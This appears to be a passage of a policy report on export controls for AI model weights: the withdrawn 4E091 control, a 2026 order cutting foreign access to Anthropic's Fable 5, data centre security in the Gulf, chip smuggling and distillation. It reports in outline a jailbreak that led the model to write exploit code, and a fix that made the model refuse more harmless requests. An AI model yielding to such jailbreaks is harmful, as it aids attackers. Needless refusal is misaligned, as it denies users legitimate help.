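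BIS would have had trouble detecting a violation, because weights can be sent abroad in minutes over an ordinary internet connection, without the customs inspection that a shipment of chips can face. The French developer's main reason to comply would have been its need for more chips, so the control on weights depended on the control on chips to be effective.

#### The long wait for repeal

4E091 stayed in the regulations for 18 months after BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Pillsbury, another law firm, wrote that companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring the entry. When BIS deleted it, the agency added no other control on weights.

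### The Fable 5 letter

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law to an AI model differently, by restricting who could use it. On June 9 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

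On June 12, 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

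The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had already used such letters to block chip sales to China, but that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

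#### Why the government acted

Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Both sides agree that the letter followed a report of a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

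Anthropic and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the outcome. If the results are right, the letter kept very little from a foreign hacker, who could have used Kimi instead.

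#### How it ended

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the letter.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic made security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

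Foreigners could use Fable 5 again on the same terms as Americans. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the government's concern about foreign access. In practice, the letter gave the government leverage over Anthropic's safeguards for all users. It did not make the weights harder to steal, because they stayed on the same guarded machines.

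### Is using a model an export?

The letter's legal basis was shaky. Bloomberg published the text on June 16, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. The other lets the government set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

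Neither provision establishes that a person who uses a model over the internet has received an export. A deemed export requires someone to "release" technology or source code to a foreigner. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 customer types a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code.

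The Commerce Department could argue that a model's answers reveal enough for a competitor to copy its abilities by distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, partly reconstruct a program's source code from its executable, yet BIS does not treat giving a foreigner the executable as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers count as a release of the model.

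A narrower theory treats a model's individual answers as the controlled technology. Just Security argues that existing law covers information needed to make controlled items, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. This theory could justify blocking instructions for building a missile guidance system, but it would not easily justify cutting off a foreign customer who wants help with a spreadsheet.

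Rozenshtein considers the weights the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology. A control on them would have affected the foreign employees who work on the model, including some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak, but not ordinary use, because Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. He thinks that in the long run it would make it very hard for American developers to hire the foreign talent they depend on.

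The old control was still formally in the regulations in June, but it would not have justified the letter either, because it exempted regular employees and did not restrict remote use of models.

### Does a control on weights do anything about theft?

Export controls on model weights would do little to stop a foreign intelligence agency from stealing them, because the controls are aimed at people who hold the weights lawfully, and a thief has already decided to break the law. They would add to the legal risk for an employee in California who steals weights, since a willful violation of the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with ten for each count of trade secret theft. A hacker in another country has little reason to fear either penalty.

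The control could still reduce theft by changing how the lawful holder behaves. Under 4E091, a company that used the license exception had to keep the weights at a site that met the security requirements. If the site didn't meet them, the company had exported the weights without a license, even if nobody had stolen anything. BIS could then seek civil penalties, which don't require proof of intent. It could also withdraw a data center operator's approval and refuse it more chips, which would probably deter a cloud company more than a fine.

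A storage condition makes carelessness punishable even if no harm results. This is an advantage over laws such as California's SB 53, whose duty to report stolen weights applies only after someone is hurt. The condition also helps a security chief justify spending money before anything goes wrong.

The control had gaps even for this purpose. As an export rule, it imposed no security duties on weights that stayed in the United States, and its reporting requirements made copies abroad hard for BIS to find. A company exporting large amounts of computing hardware under the license exception had to send BIS a certificate from the buyer, but that requirement did not cover weights. A company exporting weights had to keep records that BIS could ask to see, but BIS would not have had a list of foreign sites to inspect.

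BIS could have had such a list if it had required a report for each site that received a controlled model.

### Open-weight models

No government can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

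The US government also has little say over capable open-weight models. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of them are Chinese. He cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed-weight models in hacking ability.

If the gap is similar for other abilities, it limits how long any control on weights is useful. A closed-weight model released in January would have an open-weight equal by between May and August. A rising threshold like that of 4E091 would then exempt the closed model. Six months of secrecy can still matter, for example if software companies use the time to fix the flaws that the model can find. But a thief who needs a year to get the weights out could by then download an equally capable open-weight model.

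The US government could try to require a license before an American developer publishes weights. So far it has moved in the other direction. The administration's voluntary framework for reviewing new models reportedly leaves out open-weight ones, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. In July 2026, 25 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", according to ComplexDiscovery.

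### Free speech

Requiring a license to publish weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially hostile to *prior restraints*, rules that make people get the government's permission before they speak.

The main precedent comes from encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to share it. Export rules required him to get permission from the State Department, which refused it for both the program and his paper about it. He sued, and according to the legal publication Lawfare, a federal district court held that the paper and the source code were both speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing, and the government loosened its rules before the judges could settle the matter.

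Legal writers disagree about whether weights deserve the same protection:

- Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They would nevertheless treat limits on open release as a prior restraint.
- Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of human expression and so have a clear claim to count as pure speech. The government could then restrict them only for a compelling reason and by narrow means.
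- EFF, a digital rights group that challenged the encryption controls in the 1990s, argues that controls on language models would deprive the public of tools it needs for free expression.
- Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the question is unsettled and that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

The comparison with Snuffle is imperfect. The district court relied partly on the fact that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, and people don't read model weights to learn what the developer thinks. But researchers do study published weights to find out how models work, so publishing them can contribute to a scientific debate.

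These objections apply much more strongly to a ban on publication than to a duty to guard secrets. A developer that wants to keep its model private loses no chance to speak when BIS tells it to hire guards and limit outgoing data. BIS avoided most of the constitutional problem with 4E091 by exempting publication, and a free-speech challenge to the storage conditions would probably have failed.

The Fable 5 letter was more open to legal challenge. It took effect without notice, set no public standard that Anthropic could meet, and cut off millions of people from a source of information. On June 23 the company Legion Legaltech sued the government, arguing among other things that the model and its answers were "informational materials". The law behind most US sanctions forbids the president to restrict such materials, but the Harvard essay notes that the export regulations have no equivalent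 limit. The regulations do exempt published software, which might have given Anthropic another defense.

### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. While the proposal is pending, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

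| | ECCN 4E091 | Fable 5 letter | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a copy of a covered model abroad | License, or a site that met security rules | License | License |
| Use by foreigners over the internet | Allowed | License | Allowed |
| Publishing the weights | Allowed | Not at issue | Simplified licensing, with an exemption for technology that is already public |
| Status in December 2026 | Removed without ever being enforced | Lifted after 18 days | Draft, with advance registration |

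The Chinese draft is closer to 4E091 than to the Fable 5 letter. Like 4E091, it covers moving a model to another country but lets foreigners use a model that stays in its home country. Under the draft, a Chinese developer could sell customers in Brazil access to a restricted model running on servers in Shanghai, but it would need a license to install the model in São Paulo.

The main difference is that BIS left publication unrestricted, while China's draft appears to require a license, though a simpler one, for new open-weight releases of restricted technology. Little would change if the ministry approved nearly every release, but if it held back the strongest Chinese models, the best open-weight models would improve more slowly, and stolen American weights would keep their value for longer.

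## Are weights less safe in a data center abroad?

A developer that opens another data center has another copy of its weights to protect, whether the building is in Texas or Abu Dhabi. Comparing two new sites with the same chips, locks and software, one in each place, would show how much risk the location itself adds.

Brookings lists four risks of putting frontier AI infrastructure abroad: theft or tampering, the host government's legal powers, dependence on the host, and physical attack. Theft and the host's legal powers directly affect who gets the weights. Dependence gives the host influence over American decisions, and a physical attack can destroy a copy of the weights without giving anyone access to it.

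### What a foreign site adds

The biggest difference is that a second government has power over a data center abroad. A foreign intelligence agency that wants to steal a model from a site in Texas has to hack in, break in or recruit someone. The host government of a site abroad can use a court order or send the police, and it may be able to forbid the staff to tell anyone.

A developer can prepare for a seizure by keeping the encryption keys in another country and refusing to send them once it learns of the seizure. But machines that are already running hold decrypted weights until someone cuts their power, and the sealed-off areas on current AI chips are not designed to withstand attacks by a well-equipped laboratory. A host that openly seized an American data center would also risk its supply of chips and its relations with Washington, so secret copying is more plausible than open seizure.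 Secret copying would also give the developer no warning.

Data centers abroad also differ in who works in them and who rents space there. Many rent racks in one building to several companies, a practice called *colocation*. Shah and Feldman (2026) write in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that more than 90% of the world's public data centers operate this way, though they account for only about a fifth of global computing capacity. An American developer's servers could be inches from those of a Chinese company that has to obey Beijing's intelligence laws. Short-term local contractors often replace the equipment, and one could plant a listening device or install an altered part.

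Shah and Feldman think such tampering is possible anywhere but much easier overseas. They give no example of weights stolen this way. The risk is probably greatest at small sites that run finished models, since a developer that fills a whole building has no neighbors in it. The US government also has more power over neighbors at home. Shah and Feldman mention a Chinese-owned site in Wyoming that it closed in 2024 because the site was close to nuclear missiles and officials feared Chinese surveillance.

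American legal remedies are weaker abroad too. The Justice Department could prosecute Linwei Ding for taking Google's secrets because he worked in California. If he had worked in Abu Dhabi, American investigators would have needed Emirati help to search his home or question his colleagues. They probably would not get it if an Emirati agency had ordered the theft.

### What the location does not change

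A hacker can reach a server in Texas or Abu Dhabi over the internet, and better guards at the foreign site would not prevent that. The same administrators may also manage sites in several countries, so an intruder who steals one password at headquarters might reach copies of the weights abroad too.

Sites in the United States also have dishonest employees and depend on foreign parts, including Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. The Commerce Department drafted a rule to restrict the sale of Chinese equipment for American data centers, but Shah and Feldman report that the Trump administration shelved it in early 2026 to avoid antagonizing Beijing. IAPS expects China and Russia to see AI data centers as tempting targets for theft and sabotage, and urges Western countries to improve security at their own data centers.

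A data center's location matters a lot if the thief is the host government, or a state with more influence in the host country than in the United States, but it hardly matters if the thief is a criminal group working over the internet. "Abroad" is too broad a category for a security rule, because sites in Norway and the UAE have different governments, workers and neighbors, and either could be better protected than a carelessly run site in Texas.

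### The Gulf agreements and the first licenses

The Gulf states have the most ambitious plans to host American AI. In May 2025, Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. The UAE campus, in Abu Dhabi, was to cover ten square miles and eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power, according to The Times of Israel. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, was a project of the state-backed Emirati company G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. The United States had previously restricted chip exports to the UAE because of its close ties to China, and security concerns were still delaying the deal a month after the announcement, The New Arab reported.

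G42's subsidiary Khazna is developing the site, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Under the original plan, OpenAI and Oracle would operate the computers in the first gigawatt. An Emirati company would then control physical access and the power supply, while American companies controlled the logins. That arrangement may have changed. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that OpenAI has pulled back from other foreign Stargate sites, and that the campus has reportedly dropped the Stargate name for its first phase. Khazna said in September 2026 that it would deliver the first 200 megawatts by the end of the year.

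In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. By BIS's measure of computing power, that is about 133,000 H100s per company. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed an approved national operator only 100,000 by then. Running at 40% of their full 16-bit speed, 35,000 GB300s could train a model with 10^26 operations in just over a month.

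The companies had wanted far more chips. G42 had sought 100,000 a year and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Deliveries were also slow. Humain received some chips in December 2025, and by early July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size.

The Commerce Department said both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but it did not publish them. The public can't tell whether they covered model weights, who could enter the buildings, or what G42 had to do if the Emirati government demanded access. The Middle East Institute (2026), a think tank, raised the idea of publicizing the requirements as part of a clearer plan for exports to the Gulf. Other operators would then also know what they need to build.

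### License-free chips for the UAE

On July 10, 2026, BIS made the UAE an exception to the license requirement for Gulf states. It moved the country into Country Group A:5, which includes many of America's closest allies, and let the UAE government and approved companies buy advanced chips without a license. The approved companies include G42, Core42 and American companies such as Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Other buyers in the UAE still need a license unless BIS approves them. Nothing in BIS's summary of its November 2026 rule ends this arrangement.

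The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists BIS's reasons, including the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its investments in the United States, and its system of export controls. BIS also has an officer in the country who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods. The controls and the officer should reduce smuggling, but they have little to do with whether a technician in Abu Dhabi could copy a model.

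Just Security argues that G42 can now host frontier models without the security conditions that came with earlier shipments. It says weights may become harder to protect from cyber theft because the US government has less legal authority in the Gulf and knows less about what happens there.

Just Security also warned that the change removed limits on Chinese companies' use of Emirati data centers. BIS has since restricted some of that use. Approval under the July rule does not override BIS's restrictions on particular uses and users, which include the November rule on rented chips. G42 would therefore need a license for chips used to supply Chinese companies with more than about 758 H100s' worth of computing power, but it needs none to buy chips that will hold an American developer's best model.

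G42 and Core42 must become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply to BIS to keep their approval. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42's owners will be mostly American investors. That would give Washington more power over the company's owners and finances, but the buildings in Abu Dhabi would still be under Emirati law. The change could also give G42 more access to chips elsewhere, since the November rule exempts companies with American headquarters from the new license requirements in Malaysia and four other countries.

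### Attacks on data centers in the war with Iran

The March 1 attack hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE directly, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon divides its cloud in each region into *availability zones*, groups of data centers meant to fail independently so that customers can switch from one to another. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the attack knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. It also cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. Kahn (2026) reported disruption to banking and payments.

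On April 3, Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening to destroy the Stargate campus if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants, according to The Next Web (2026). In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iran said it had fired missiles at Amazon's sites in Bahrain, and satellite images showed damage to two of the sites. Fattah and colleagues reported in September that Amazon still described its service in the region as degraded.

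None of these attacks is known to have exposed model weights. A damaged building creates some risk of theft, because guards may leave, and rescue workers and repair crews need to get in. But AI chips lose the contents of their memory when the power fails, and a thief can't read an encrypted disk without the key. The greater danger is to training, because an attack could destroy months of checkpoints unless the operator keeps backups elsewhere, and each backup is another copy to protect from theft.

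The UAE has responded by planning to replace the single campus with a network of smaller sites, some of them underground and with air defenses, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). The article relays a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, and Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan. Smaller sites are harder to destroy all at once, but they are also harder to protect from thieves, because each site that runs the same model has its own copy of the weights, its own locks and its own technicians.

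Protection from missiles also raises the cost of a data center. Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, told Fattah and colleagues that features such as walls and protection for servers could add 5 to 7%. Brookings doubts that even underground construction, jamming and air defenses would reliably stop repeated swarms of cheap drones or protect the surrounding power supply.

### The case for building abroad

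Large AI data centers need a lot of electricity, and Brookings notes that a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States. Some counties have stopped approving data centers, and several states are considering doing the same. *The Answer to America’s Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026) proposes partnerships abroad as a solution. But Brookings also notes that the United States is still among the fastest countries at supplying new sites with power.

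The Gulf's advantage in speed was small even before the war. Just Security cites a model in which a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months to connect in the UAE and 24 in the United States. It assumes that the war delays construction by six months, raises building costs, excluding computer equipment, by 10%, and adds yearly insurance costing 0.5% of the investment. On these assumptions, the UAE site takes 28 months and earns less than an American one. The insurance would cost $150 million a year for a $30 billion campus.

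Gulf governments also have money to invest. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, raised a $49 billion AI fund in July 2026, and state-backed investors from the region own stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. But this money doesn't have to go to data centers in the Gulf. MGX has put some of it into a data center in France, and the UAE has invested over $1 trillion in the United States. America's largest technology companies can also pay for a great deal themselves. The Carnegie Endowment puts their spending on computing clusters in 2026 at about $670 billion. Foreign capital matters more to developers without that kind of revenue.

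One argument for sharing data centers with allies is that it would add to American computing power and tie important countries to American technology. The Middle East Institute describes competition with China as a "compute marathon" that the United States can win only by building more, including overseas. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended continuing to work with the UAE and Saudi Arabia on secure data centers, with safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States in computing power.

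These benefits could justify accepting some added risk to weights, but they don't reduce that risk. A foreign government's stake in an American developer might reduce it, because the government would lose money if someone stole the developer's best model. But the government could also use its position as an investor to learn more about how the model works.

### Would refused buyers turn to China?

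Trump administration officials promoted the Abu Dhabi campus as a way to steer Gulf states toward American rather than Chinese technology. On this view, if Washington refuses to sell chips, Huawei will, and the United States will lose both the revenue and its influence over how the data center operates.

The argument depends on China's ability to supply the chips. Chinese companies have been renting American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere, which suggests that China has few comparable ones to spare, though that could change within the life of a data center. But the UAE is keeping its options open even without being refused chips. Just Security interprets MGX's investment in the French site, which is built around the developer Mistral, as a sign that Abu Dhabi wants alternatives to both American and Chinese AI.

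A sale lost to Huawei would not directly endanger American weights, because an American developer would be unlikely to put its best model in a data center full of Chinese chips. The loss would be commercial and diplomatic. The weights could be at risk indirectly if the host country came to rely more on Chinese network equipment and technicians while American companies still ran models nearby. Washington can reduce that risk by selling chips on condition that the operator removes Chinese equipment and accepts inspections. The fear of losing buyers to China therefore supports setting security conditions that buyers will accept, but it gives little reason to drop them.

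Trump has also used competition with China to argue against building abroad. On November 20, 2026, he said he would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that built data centers in other countries, "because China will take all of them" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He said his administration would not allow a planned site in Finland. He gave no details of how the tax would work and said he had not yet told his own officials about it. Such a tax would discourage companies from building abroad regardless of how well a site was guarded.

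### Training abroad and running models abroad

A thief can steal a model's weights from a site that trains the model or one that runs it, but these sites differ in what else there is to steal and how an operator can defend them.

| | Training abroad | Running finished models abroad |
|---|---|---|
| What the site holds | Unreleased weights, checkpoints, training data and methods | Weights of the models the developer chose to send |
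| Number of sites | Few | Many, if customers are in many countries |
| Outside connection | Can be slow or absent | Has to carry customers' traffic |
| Tampering | Hard to detect, because the weights keep changing | Easier to detect, by comparison with a trusted copy |
| Reason to be abroad | Cheap power, faster construction, investors' money | Faster answers, local laws on where data may be kept |

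Theft from a training facility would usually do more damage, because the thief would get a model that nobody else has yet, along with some of the methods behind it. Brookings puts sites that run models for a developer's own research in the same high-risk category as training sites. This makes sense because those models may also be unreleased, and their output may reveal the developer's methods.

Running finished models probably exposes weights more often than training does, because it requires more copies and a permanent connection to customers. It may also become a larger part of the industry. Brookings cites a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey that, from 2027, running models will use more energy than training them, though another study it cites found the trend unclear.

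Many services have little commercial need to run models near their users. Abu Dhabi is about 11,400 kilometers from Virginia, so a signal in an optical fiber takes at least 114 milliseconds to go there and back, and perhaps 200 on real cable routes. A model that writes 20 tokens a second takes 25 seconds to produce a 500-token answer, so the distance adds less than 1% to the total time. Distance matters more for spoken conversation and for AI agents that send hundreds of short requests one after another. Where local law requires data to stay in the country, the developer may have to run the model there.

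A developer could keep training and unreleased models at home, or in a few countries it trusts, without slowing responses to customers. In riskier countries, it could run only older or less capable models. The British estimate is that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed-weight ones in hacking ability. If that is right, a thief who stole a closed-weight model that had been kept out of those countries for seven months would gain little hacking ability beyond what a free download offers. During those seven months, customers there could use the model on servers elsewhere, if their own laws allowed it.

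## Do chip restrictions make weights safer than other measures would?

Events in November 2026 showed that BIS has real power over data center operators abroad. Within three weeks of the rule on rented chips, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro had reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans on hold, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up a $150 million contract to rent chips in Indonesia, according to *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (Radar Digital, 2026).

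Operators that react quickly to a rule about their customers would probably also accept rules about guards, staff and outgoing data. In 2025, Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage* noted that a shortage of advanced chips gave other countries more reason to comply with American controls.

But BIS used its leverage in November to keep computing power from Chinese companies, and none of these operators had to guard weights any better. The leverage also depends on whether operators expect the rules to last, because an operator that thinks Washington may trade a rule away has less reason to redesign a building to satisfy it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them robustly, and predicts something in between.

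Chip restrictions can also reduce the number of places that hold a copy of the weights. Suppose a developer runs its model at 20 sites, and each has a 1% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 18%. With 10 sites, it is just under 10%.

Refusing a chip sale prevents a copy of secret weights only if the data center would have run a closed-weight model, and many would not. Bresnick (2026) reports in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model to customers. Its weights are free to download, so a data center that runs only that model has no secret weights to steal. Developers can also reduce the number of copies of their weights without help from BIS.

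### How short of chips would a thief be?

China makes far fewer AI chips than it wants. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, its leading designer, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. In November 2026 DeepSeek reportedly capped free users' daily use and cut off their long conversations to save computing power (Lim 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). If DeepSeek is that short of chips, it would have to take some away from existing customers to run a stolen model widely.

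Smuggled and rented chips make the shortage much less severe. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that they probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power. Rented foreign chips alone gave Chinese users the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and were forecast to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. That forecast came out three weeks before BIS announced the November rule. At the rate in the earlier example, a million H100s could run the trillion-weight model for about a billion people a day.

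Nobody has directly counted smuggled chips, so researchers look for mismatches in trade records. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the gap, because smugglers have a reason to mislead Malaysian customs about a shipment's contents or destination. Differences in how the two countries keep records could also explain part of it.

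Nanos and colleagues found a larger mismatch for Taiwan. The value of servers that China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. Part of the gap has an innocent explanation. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as Taiwan-China trade only in China's figures. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which companies may sell to China freely.

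The price is the stronger clue, because servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian figures averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. Nanos and colleagues estimate at least about $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 each, that is 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. They conclude from other data, which they sell to subscribers, that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. An H100 uses very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them.

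Some of the chips reached buyers whom the controls specifically target, including universities on US blacklists, according to Yang (2026) in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

These estimates overlap and rely on assumptions about prices and customs codes, so they shouldn't be added together. They still make it hard to argue that a chip shortage would stop the Chinese state, or a large Chinese company, from using a stolen model. At most, a shortage would limit how many people could use the model at once.

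The November rule should reduce renting more than smuggling. An operator in Malaysia that rents to Chinese companies wants to buy more chips later, so BIS can threaten to block those purchases. That threat doesn't help with a smuggled server, which is already in China. Chinese companies also have a legal alternative, since they may build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

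### Can BIS check what operators do?

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, shows how long enforcement can take. It bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals. Renting out the chips was legal at the time, but investigators suspect that some went to China.

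*Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that the US Commerce and Justice departments noticed suspicious activity in 2024. Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. In May 2025, American investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. US officials later inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and the Justice Department then began a criminal investigation. In November 2026, the two departments were still promising to act on any crimes they found.

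That is about two years from the first suspicion, even though the case involved billions of dollars of bulky equipment and a paper trail in several countries. Stolen weights leave no customs record. If an operator promised to limit outgoing data and then quietly removed the limit, BIS would need an engineer at the site to find out, and an inspection after a theft could not recover the weights.

In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. If they worked in pairs and each pair inspected one data center a week, they could visit about 300 a year, but they also have to check buyers of machine tools, aircraft parts and many other goods. In 2025 the Institute for Progress recommended better enforcement capacity as part of the White House's AI plan.

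A security condition can still work if someone other than BIS does most of the checking. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made each approved operator hire an accredited auditor every year, so BIS could have concentrated its own inspections on the sites with bad or suspicious reports. Such audits would find missing guards and badly configured networks, but they would be much less effective against an operator whose own government had ordered it to deceive the auditor.

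### Does a shortage of chips encourage theft?

A company that can't buy enough chips to train a good model has more reason to steal one or to copy its abilities through distillation. There is much better evidence of this for distillation than for theft. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company records and government documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026).

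A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that developers short of computing power liked being able to reuse the answer to one expensive query many times. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They could then reuse the examples without querying OpenAI's model again.

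A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that distillation is a reason to keep the chip controls, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so restricting them limits both ordinary training and copying. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* says that answers from a stronger model don't always improve a weaker one, and may not help with some important training methods.

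A rough calculation suggests that chip limits do little to restrict the copying step itself. Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic said three Chinese developers collected contained 2,000 tokens, for 32 billion tokens in total. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token:

6 × 1 trillion weights × 32 billion tokens ≈ 1.9 × 10^23 operations

757 H100s running at 40% of their full 16-bit speed could do this distillation in about a week. The November rule lets one data center rent that many to Chinese companies without a license. But the developer must first have a capable trillion-weight model to train on the answers, and building that model takes far more computing power. Chip controls therefore restrict distillation mainly by making that model harder to build.

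Whether a chip shortage makes stealing weights more attractive depends on what the thief wants. A Chinese developer might need six months to train the equal of a closed-weight model and have enough chips to serve ten million people with it. Stealing the model would let it serve those people six months earlier, a gain of 60 million user-months. With half the chips, training would take 12 months, but the developer could serve only five million people, so the gain would be the same. The shortage increases the time saved by theft but reduces how much the developer can do with the stolen model.

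An intelligence agency that steals the same model for hacking needs only a few servers to run it, so a chip shortage would barely limit its use of the model. Halving the country's chips would, however, double the head start the agency gains from the theft, from six months to 12. If scarcity encourages any kind of theft, it is probably theft by a state for its own use, which is also the hardest to prevent.

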